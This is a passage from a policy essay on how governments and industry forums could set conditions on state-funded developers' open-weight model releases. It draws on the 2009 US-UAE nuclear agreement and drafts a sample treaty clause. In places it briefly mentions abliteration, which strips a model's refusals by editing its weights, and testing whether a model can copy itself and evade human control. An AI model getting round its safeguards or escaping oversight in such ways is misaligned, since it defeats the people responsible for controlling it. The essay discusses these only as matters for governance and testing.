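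Such broad agreement required a very mild text. It recommends open-source AI applications "where appropriate", because they can help people reuse and adapt AI in different sectors. Its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and some companies made separate commitments at the summit. It includes no threshold or request for testing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all. The declaration gives mild encouragement to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model.

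China objects to Pax Silica as an exclusive bloc and prefers to work through the UN. All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Open models are a cheap way to build that capacity, and participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought that China had helped other countries more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. Chinese diplomats therefore have a reason to resist strict conditions on releasing open models.

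The UN's scientific panel gave the meeting a report on AI's risks, but the panel's chairs declined to recommend policies. Tse and colleagues cite the report's argument that shared risk thresholds are urgently needed, but no UN body has set any.

On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be the natural place to work on it, but the General Assembly has authorised no sessions after that. If governments agreed on how to treat open weights, which they have so far avoided doing, a framework could give the laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing the same standard as those in Abu Dhabi and Zurich.

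Chinese laboratories also supply ideas for this diplomacy, although the usual hope is that diplomats will influence the laboratories. A group at the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Qiao Yu of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory belonged to the writing group for the conference's report on a global safety framework.

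### Talks with the United States

The United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, listed the risks of open-source models among the subjects expected to come up in September. Officials discussed AI alongside trade that month, and China Daily (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two presidents then agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

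These talks are not known to have produced any condition on releasing open models. The incident channel would operate after something had gone wrong, though a warning could still help the other country defend its networks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' agreements produce little cooperation unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Both countries have people who can evaluate models, but they have not agreed on thresholds.

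Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the right subject for open weights. If the two governments agreed on a test, China's commerce ministry could require it as part of registration and apply it to both public laboratories and private companies.

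## Industry forums and the state-funded developers outside them

Shanghai AI Laboratory had not promised anyone a safety framework, but it wrote one that drew on published work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies can therefore influence a state-funded developer without diplomacy. The largest American developers have run a permanent industry forum since 2023, and AI companies signed two more sets of promises in 2026, one in New Delhi and one in Paris. The forum and these promises raise the same questions as the governments' agreements, starting with whether they cover any state-funded developer.

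### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. All six are American companies, and none is a state-funded developer. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, the members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives. It does not lobby. It works mostly on severe risks to public safety, such as AI helping people with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks.

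According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

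One of the membership criteria is close to a release condition. Applicants must have a process for reviewing the safety of their models and show that it "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A developer that releases models on schedule regardless of test results should not be admitted. But the criteria set no threshold at which a member must delay release, and the Forum has not published a procedure for dealing with a member whose reviews become a formality.

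The Forum also defines "frontier" more broadly than the Seoul pledge did. A model counts if it outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

### Whether the two public developers could join

The Technology Innovation Institute and the Apertus team would both have trouble, for different reasons. The judgements below are inferences from what each has published.

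| Criterion | Technology Innovation Institute | Apertus team |
|---|---|---|
| Able to build or deploy frontier models | Probably in 2023, doubtful now | No, and does not aim to |
| Published guidelines on severe risks | No | Reported its tests, but no thresholds |
| Safety review that can delay a release | None published | Informal |
| Support for safety research | Some, by its own account | Yes, mainly by publishing its data, code and checkpoints |
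| Three years of fees and participation | Could afford it | Unclear who would join and pay |

Falcon-180B would probably have met the Forum's definition when it came out in September 2023. The comparison would have excluded GPT-4, which was six months old, and ChatGPT, which was less than a year old, so Falcon had to beat only older systems such as GPT-3. A new Falcon model would have to beat the best models of December 2025, which is out of reach for a model with 34 billion parameters. The institute could still argue that it has the expertise and the money, which is all the criterion strictly requires.

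The institute's bigger problem is that it has no safety framework. The Forum's membership criteria include published guidelines on severe risks, and the institute promised almost exactly that at Seoul but did not deliver it. Publishing the guidelines now could fulfil that promise and meet the criterion.

The Apertus team does not meet the Forum's capability requirement, because it is not trying to compete with frontier models. It does better on safety review, because a worse result in the weapons-related tests of its model could apparently have delayed the release. The Forum also admits "member firms", while Apertus is a joint project of two universities and a supercomputing centre, so one of them would have to apply on behalf of the others.

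A better candidate is MBZUAI, which released K2 Horizon. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a leading open model can plausibly outperform any model that is a year old. K2 Horizon's largest version may do so on coding and agentic work, though perhaps not on expert science. The teams left in South Korea's national contest could make a similar case. MBZUAI has published detailed safety tests, but it did not test whether the model could help with weapons, one of the Forum's main concerns.

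### What members share with one another

Members' main advantage over outsiders is access to confidential information. In March 2025 the companies signed an agreement on sharing it, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes as voluntary. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers threats, flaws in models such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and "capabilities of concern" such as skill at hacking, help with weapons, or acting autonomously. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives possible attackers and their methods as examples of threats.

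A developer that publishes weights would get less from some of this than the current members do. A company that hosts its own model can block a newly reported jailbreak for every user, while an open-weight developer can only fix the next version. But a warning about poisoned data, which is text planted to corrupt the models trained on it, would be useful to anyone about to train on a large part of the web, as the Swiss team did.

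Information about capabilities is the most relevant to a release. Suppose one member discovered that models of a certain strength could give real help with making a pathogen. An institute that knew this could test its own model of similar strength before publishing it, but an institute outside the Forum might learn of the problem only after its weights were public.

The members probably would not tell a foreign government's laboratory such things. A list of unrepaired flaws in American models would interest any intelligence service, and American officials have worried for years about where technology goes after it reaches Abu Dhabi. Secrecy itself would be awkward for the Swiss team, because the project's main selling point is that it publishes nearly everything.

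In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. It also describes how a developer might voluntarily and informally brief a government agency on a new capability or early red-team results, on terms both agree to. This assumes that the developer and the government are separate, whereas in Abu Dhabi a briefing from the institute to its government would be an internal report.

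### What outsiders can already read

In testimony to a hearing in June 2026, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, distinguished the private channel from the material on capabilities, risks and safety practices on the Forum's website (Meserole, 2026). Anyone can use the public material. Since the start of 2025, the Forum has published technical reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and the management of advanced cyber risks, as well as an update on nuclear security.

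The report on capability assessments explains how developers test whether a model increases the risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a snapshot of emerging industry practice, so it describes what companies do more than it sets a standard they must meet.

Lack of guidance is not a convincing explanation for the Technology Innovation Institute's silence. The Forum published a brief on the components of a safety framework on 8 November 2024, three months before the Seoul deadline, and the institute could have followed it for free. The Forum published another brief, on thresholds, on 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline.

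### The New Delhi commitments

The company pledge at the New Delhi summit covers state-funded developers much better. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced on 19 February 2026, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They include all six members of the Frontier Model Forum and at least two state-funded developers. Sarvam builds models under the IndiaAI Mission, and BharatGen is a government-funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

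The signatories promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their models and to improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures. The usage findings are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. According to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, India's IT ministry wants the usage data as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity.

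Neither promise sets conditions for releasing a model, so a signatory could publish the weights of a dangerous model and still keep both. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes the commitments as voluntary pledges, and progress reports are expected to go through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, in which developers describe their own practices.

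The promise about usage is also harder to keep for developers that release open weights than for companies that run chatbots and can count what their users ask for. Open-weight developers can't see what people do with their copies, so BharatGen or Sarvam could report only on downloads or on services they host themselves.

The language promise could do more for safety. Safeguards are weaker in some languages than in others, so a developer could improve safety by testing how its model responds to harmful requests in Hindi or Tamil. But it could also keep its New Delhi promise by testing only translation and general knowledge. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as making models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets, which suggests that most signatories will concentrate on performance.

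This fit the rest of the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the series shifted its focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's practical effects at New Delhi, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) judges that safety was not a core theme. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

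IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that the Indian developers took part alongside the global companies. This shows at least that state-funded developers will join an industry pledge when their own government hosts it and the promises require little of them.

### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Heads of government and chief executives signed the same text, so it is part political declaration and part industry pledge. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the first signatories and noted that the text was open to new ones. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had a different list.

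| | List of 9 November | Changes in the list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added |
| Companies | American: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. European: Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia. Others: Cohere and Sakana AI | Sakana AI missing, with no reason given |

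Four civil society organisations also supported the first version, among them SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. The wording also differs slightly between versions. In the version from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification to that list.

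The UAE, Switzerland, South Korea, Singapore, India and China are on neither list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions but that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. As EU members, France, Finland and the Netherlands indirectly help fund OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA, but the European Commission, which awards the money, did not sign.

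Domyn stands out on the list because it has made promises about frontier models and also leads the EUROPA consortium, which is preparing one of the largest state-funded open models in Europe. Its signature does not bind its partners in the consortium, though, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Domyn had the authority to make a given decision about EUROPA's weights.

### What "where appropriate" does

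Developers that signed the Call commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Later in the same sentence they add "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

The text does not assign anyone else to decide what is appropriate, so the developer decides. Domyn could skip outside testing on the grounds that it would be disproportionate for a model well behind the frontier, or that Domyn had no existing arrangement with an evaluator, and nobody could easily show that it had broken its promise. The promise also sets no deadline, so an evaluation a month after publication would satisfy it, even though the results could no longer affect the release of an open model.

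Some qualification is reasonable, because skilled evaluators are scarce and testing every small model for a national language would waste their time. The Call could have exempted models below a stated level of capability, or let a safety institute choose which models to test.

In a stronger passage, all the signatories jointly commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment includes independent evaluation and is not qualified by "where appropriate". If a government adopted a release condition, a signatory could hardly object to it in principle. But the commitment only applies once an authority has set a standard, and a developer would usually have to obey such a standard anyway. It is also unclear how the commitment applies in the EU, where the AI Office, which is not a national authority, supervises general-purpose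 models.

The Call at least discusses open weights, which the Seoul texts did not. The developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. They also say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open development. These statements do not commit them to any action, but it would now be harder for Domyn or Mistral to treat refusal rates on the original model as sufficient evidence of safety.

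The promised shutdown mechanism, which got much of the attention, does almost nothing for open models. It will let developers stop model operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Call lacks effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it has no shared risk limits. This seems right for open weights. The planned public repository of test methods and results could be more useful to a university than any of the promises, if the signatories build it.

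### In favour of forums

Industry forums are better than governments at technical detail. Ministers at Seoul hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds, while the Forum published two documents on them in the first half of 2025. The people who run the tests wrote these documents, which cover decisions a laboratory has to make, such as how to assess a capability and what to do about the result.

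Industry forums are also often faster than government bodies. The Forum published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025, while the government safety institutes completed their first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. Technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), but setting up a new forum quickly is useful only if the forum produces something.

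Engineers at competing companies are also more likely to admit a flaw to one another in a private channel than in a public report or to a regulator. The information-sharing agreement shows that six competitors were willing to try this. Outsiders can't easily tell how often they use the channel or whether a warning has ever delayed a release.

The best evidence for the industry route comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had made no pledge, and from Naver, which published a framework within weeks of signing the Seoul pledge. A laboratory that already wants to be careful can learn how from these documents, whatever agreements its government has signed.

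### Against forums

Industry forums have difficulty reaching state-funded laboratories that do not want to join them. The Frontier Model Forum is designed for companies at the frontier, which fund it, sit on its board and decide what counts as good practice. A public institute that joined would be heavily outnumbered by American corporations, and some governments fund their own models to depend less on those corporations.

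Members also choose which promises to make, and only three of the Forum's six members signed the Paris Call. A developer that signs and then does nothing may face little more than some bad publicity, as the six signatories without a Seoul framework have found.

Bad publicity threatens a public institute less than it threatens a company, which may lose customers, investors or a regulator's goodwill if it looks careless. The Forum has little other leverage over the Technology Innovation Institute. The Forum's reports are free, so it could withhold only its private channel, which the institute has managed without.

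Some of the largest companies seem to accept that voluntary promises are too weak. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (AFP, 2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the new body's planned name and notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

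FINRA can fine and expel its members, so a body with similar powers would address the complaint about sanctions. But expulsion from FINRA is serious because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Lausanne can release an open model without belonging to any such body, and only a government could make membership a requirement.

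## Could a technology agreement set conditions on model releases?

No agreement between governments has yet required a state-funded developer to meet any condition before it publishes weights. But the United States and the UAE have traded technology for restraint before, in a 2009 agreement on civil nuclear energy in which the UAE gave up the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador who signed it for the UAE, also issued his embassy's statement on the AI partnership in 2025.

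### The 2009 nuclear agreement

The UAE wanted nuclear power stations but had almost no nuclear expertise. The United States worried about enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a weapon. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country can run reactors without doing either. DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that most countries with civilian nuclear programmes import enriched uranium.

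The UAE's promise became firmer in stages. It renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a policy paper of March 2008 and did so again the next month in a memorandum with the United States that was not legally binding. The two governments signed a full agreement in January 2009, then reopened it after President Obama took office, mainly to write the ban into the text. Under Article 7 of the final version (U.S. Government, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009), the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or carry out either process there. No American partner had previously accepted such an obligation in this kind of agreement. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009), one speaker stressed that the provision was "not merely a pledge". The UAE's international promises on AI safety have not gone beyond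 the memorandum stage.

The agreement binds the UAE, but the company that was to run the reactors, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, is based in Abu Dhabi, whose government set the programme's agenda. The same division between federation and emirate separates the UAE's diplomats from the Technology Innovation Institute. Article 7 deals with this division by covering the whole territory, whoever owns the plant. The UAE then passed a federal law that prohibits enrichment and reprocessing, requires licences for nuclear material and creates a federal regulator, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* explains. The regulator's first director general had been a senior official at the American nuclear regulator. The state company therefore had to obey a domestic law and a licensing body, so its obligations did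 not depend on the treaty alone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks compliance. Before the United States would license any exports, the UAE had to give up an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material and bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more sites. It did so in December 2010. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, American inspectors acceptable to the UAE could take over.

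If the UAE seriously violates the ban, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for anything it takes back, and should try to give the UAE time to correct an accidental violation. The ban continues after the agreement ends, for as long as the supplied items remain usable in the UAE.

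### Why the ban held

When the UAE agreed to give up enrichment, it had no enrichment plant and had already decided not to build one. In return, the United States promised to try to keep the UAE's supply of reactor fuel reliable, which is a lasting benefit because a reactor needs new fuel for decades. Prestige mattered too. Nour Eid, a researcher on nuclear ambitions in the Middle East, told DW that the UAE cared more about being the first Arab country with nuclear power than about any military use. An enrichment plant would have put that reputation at risk.

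The UAE's commitment to the ban came into question in 2015, when the nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Al Otaiba had told him the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its promise, according to an Associated Press report carried by Dawn. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position, and the episode led to no change.

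In July 2026 the United States itself added to the strain by signing a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds that the deal includes a pathway to enriching uranium up to 20%. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that a two-year study must first examine whether enrichment makes commercial sense, but that Saudi Arabia may be free to go ahead after ten years even if the study finds that it does not. President Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, though the text contains no such condition. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement is likely to come into force in December.

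In 2009 the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for consultations about "the possibility of amending" the agreement. This is a little weaker than the right to renegotiate that Eid describes, because Article 7 applies until both sides agree on an amendment. The UAE can still fairly complain that it accepted the strictest terms in the region and that its neighbour got more by holding out.

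### Enrichment plants and model weights

A similar bargain over AI would offer advanced chips in return for restraint in publishing weights. Chips are scarce enough to bargain with, and the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). But a chip, unlike a reactor, doesn't need refuelling, so the supplier's influence depends on the buyer wanting the next generation of chips. The UAE would also be giving up more than it did in 2009, when it had no enrichment plant. Its laboratories already publish models, and its leaders are proud of that.

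A breach would be much easier to detect than a secret enrichment plant, because a developer that publishes weights tells everyone where to find them. But inspectors could not tell from outside whether the model was dangerous enough for the restriction to apply, or whether the developer had done the tests it reported. They would also have almost no warning, because uploading a finished model takes hours. An enrichment plant takes years to build, which gives inspectors a chance to notice it and diplomats time to argue about it.

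The greatest difference from nuclear agreements is that a model's release cannot be undone after a breach. A government can close an enrichment plant, and the United States can take back nuclear fuel. But if the UAE returned every American chip after a laboratory had published a dangerous model, copies of the model would still be in circulation. A 90-day notice period could therefore serve only as a punishment here.

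### How American export law treats published models

The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on civilian technology with possible military uses, generally do not apply to unclassified technology and software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Licensing the export of something foreigners can download would achieve little. A developer can therefore usually take its technology outside the controls by publishing it. China's commerce ministry, by contrast, can treat the publication of weights as an export and has had developers register before publishing.

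The Biden administration kept this principle even when it decided to control AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, covered the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced weights in every country, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that open weights were exempt.

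ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a second exemption from the rule, for closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. This threshold would have risen whenever someone published a model trained with more operations. If a laboratory in Abu Dhabi had published a model trained with twice as much computing as any earlier open one, the release would have exempted that model and every closed model in the world trained with less computing.

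The rule also applied to some weights produced outside the United States, so Washington was prepared to regulate models that foreigners had trained. That is the hardest legal step in influencing a laboratory like MBZUAI's. But Washington didn't apply the rule to published models, which nobody can recall. The rule was meant to keep valuable models from rivals, and a government gains nothing by requiring a licence for a file it no longer controls. That reason applies only after publication, however, and doesn't explain why a government should have no say beforehand.

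The rule never took full effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The administration has since dropped plans for a general replacement. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* still refers to a policy of non-enforcement, so the rule may still exist but go unenforced. Some older chip controls remain in effect, including a licence requirement for chips going to companies based in China or Macau, wherever those companies want to use them.

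The United States has no general export control in force on model weights, open or closed. It still controls exports of AI chips, and under the export rule of July 2026 an Emirati laboratory probably needs approval to receive them. The United States would therefore have to attach any condition on model releases to chip exports.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposed such a bargain in July 2024. He called it "Chips for Peace" after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to share peaceful nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons.

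Members would make three commitments. They would regulate the most advanced AI models in their own territory to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe models, for example through subsidised access or help in adapting models to local needs. And they would keep chips and large amounts of cloud computing from countries that refused to join. The second commitment would compensate members for accepting the first, and the third would stop outsiders from undercutting them. An international body would set standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would review each other, to check that they had done so. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to chips.

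O'Keefe says little about open weights, but his approach to safety rules would cover them. Governments would test a model for specific dangerous capabilities before anyone deployed it. The agreement would apply only to models with those capabilities, and would set clear rules on whether and how developers could deploy them.

A more recent proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would make the exchange stricter. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

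O'Keefe himself concedes several of the best objections. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them would block more legitimate use. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and nobody yet knows how to verify at an acceptable cost what a chip has been used for. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, an agreement without China would be much weaker.

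He thinks the plan works best when private companies do most of the development, because asking states to regulate their own projects "may be harder". The UAE, Switzerland and Spain would all be regulating their own projects. The nuclear precedent suggests that this problem is manageable when the rule is a simple prohibition and foreign inspectors check compliance. A rule that depends on judging how dangerous a model is gives a government much more room to favour its own laboratory.

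Others would object to using chips as leverage for safety. Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts a "strategy of control", which keeps the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies, at one end of the range of possible policies. O'Keefe's club would be larger, because he would admit most states that accept the rules, but it would seem much the same to a country that refused. The United States may also already be using this leverage to make other demands, each of which leaves it less to trade for safety tests. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, advises Washington to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards that stop them overtaking the United States in computing. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) approved licence-free chips for the UAE's government and certain companies, it announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching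 investments in American AI infrastructure.

### A sample clause

A bargain between two governments could be much smaller than Chips for Peace. The sketch below shows what the United States and the UAE might add to their AI partnership.

> 1. Each government shall ensure that no state-funded developer in its territory publishes the weights of a covered model without giving both governments 30 days' notice and submitting the model to a joint safety test.
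> 2. A developer is state-funded if a national, state or emirate government owns it, or paid for more than half of the model's training, including computing time.
> 3. A model is covered if it scores above an agreed level on a short list of public tests of coding, science and agentic work.
> 4. Testers from both governments shall examine the model on the developer's own computers, then retrain it to remove its refusals and test it again.
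> 5. The model fails if it gives substantially more help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons than models already open to the public, or if it can copy itself and evade human control.
> 6. If the testers do not report within 30 days, the developer may publish, unless the testers have asked for a single 30-day extension.
> 7. If the model fails, the developer shall withhold the weights until a changed version passes, but may still offer the model over the internet with safeguards.
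> 8. If a developer publishes in breach of this clause, the other government may suspend new deliveries of chips to that developer.

The first two paragraphs bind governments, but their wording covers laboratories. Like Article 7, they apply to the whole territory, so they would cover the Technology Innovation Institute even though it belongs to Abu Dhabi and not to the federation. The UAE would still need a domestic rule. A federal law would be the closest parallel to 2009, but a letter from the Executive Council in Abu Dhabi to the research council could have the same effect on the institute within a week. MBZUAI would need its own instruction. The clause would have little effect on the American side, because private companies build the leading American models.

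The third paragraph uses ordinary benchmarks because a developer can run them cheaply and outsiders can repeat them. It is meant to exempt most models. A 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect would fall well below any sensible threshold, and the institute could publish it without notifying anyone.

The United States could test models through CAISI, which already works with developers and foreign safety institutes. The UAE does not belong to the international network of such institutes and would have to name a testing body, preferably one outside the research council. The UAE could hire experienced foreigners at first, as it did for its nuclear regulator. If the two teams disagreed, a third institute, such as the British or Korean one, could decide. Testing the model on the developer's computers would reduce the risk that the weights leak.

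Like the Diffusion Rule, the fifth paragraph compares the model with models that are already public, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is free to download. The rule compared the amount of computing used in training, but the fifth paragraph compares particular dangerous abilities. A large open model that is poor at biology would therefore not justify releasing a smaller one that is good at it. One reckless release anywhere would still lower the standard for everyone.

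Thirty days is short for a proper assessment of biological risks, so the clause allows an extension. American developers accept roughly the same period under their government's voluntary scheme. The deadline protects the UAE, since without one the Americans could block a release by never finishing the test.

Suspending chips for one laboratory is a mild penalty compared with ending nuclear cooperation, but that makes it easier to believe.

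If these conditions had been in force when MBZUAI published K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, the university would have had to give notice by 4 August. They would probably have covered the largest K2 Horizon model. The testers would have examined its early checkpoints and run the weapons tests that the university left out. Chinese open models of similar strength were already available, so the model would quite possibly have passed and come out on the planned date. Everyone else would have learned something about the risks, with little loss to the university.

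### What the UAE would want in return

The UAE would not accept this for nothing. The terms it obtained in 2009 are a good guide to what it might ask for.

| Term of the nuclear agreement | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| The United States tries to ensure a reliable supply of fuel | Licence-free chips for both laboratories for as long as they comply |
| The United States does not withhold consent for commercial advantage | A promise not to delay a model in order to protect American companies |
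| Terms no less favourable than those of other states in the region | The same conditions for Saudi Arabia's developers |
| Protection for information from inspections | A ban on copying weights or passing test results to competitors |
| Fair market value for anything the United States takes back | Payment for any chips the UAE has to return |

The commercial promise might be the most important, because American companies compete with Emirati models and Abu Dhabi would suspect that this competition had influenced a failed test. The equal-terms promise should also be stronger than in 2009, when it gave the UAE only a right to consultations. A clause that lapsed if Saudi Arabia got easier conditions would give Washington a reason to keep its own standard.

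The two governments could start without a treaty. If MBZUAI or the institute applied for approval to receive chips, the bureau could ask for notice and testing as a condition. This would be quick, and the nuclear case also began with a non-binding memorandum. But the arrangement would be fragile, because the next administration could drop the condition and the laboratory would have no lasting promise in exchange.

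### Washington's own support for open models

The main political objection is that the United States promotes open models, most recently in the Joint Statement of June 2026, and would look foolish asking a partner to hold one back. The nuclear agreement partly answers this objection by showing that a country can support a technology and still restrict its most dangerous part. It promoted nuclear energy and affirmed both countries' "inalienable right" to develop it, but ruled out enrichment. The comparison is limited because American officials had opposed the spread of enrichment for decades, while they have shown no comparable concern about open weights. Their 2025 rule on model weights excluded open ones.

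The complaint that American companies publish weights too is harder to answer. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia has released its Nemotron models, and no law makes either company wait for a test first. An Emirati official could reasonably ask why a university in Abu Dhabi should meet a condition that a company in California does not. The UAE accepted an unequal nuclear agreement in 2009, since the United States kept its own weapons and all the technology behind them. But an American enrichment plant did not give anyone else uranium, whereas an American open model is available everywhere once it is published. An unequal rule for weights would therefore do little for safety, besides being unfair to the UAE.

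The United States could reduce the problem by asking its own companies for the same 30 days before they publish a covered model. The voluntary scheme would be the obvious place to do this, but in August 2026 the White House was discussing whether to exempt open-weight models from it. If that exemption goes ahead, American negotiators will have a weak answer when Abu Dhabi asks for equal treatment.

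China raises the same difficulty, because its developers publish strong models and would not be bound by the clause. The comparison with public models resolves most of this difficulty, since an Emirati laboratory could always match what Chinese laboratories had already released. It would have to wait only before publishing a model more dangerous than any already available. No Emirati model is known to have met that condition yet, so this may be a good time to negotiate. The UAE would give up very little for now, as in 2009, when it had no enrichment plant to close.
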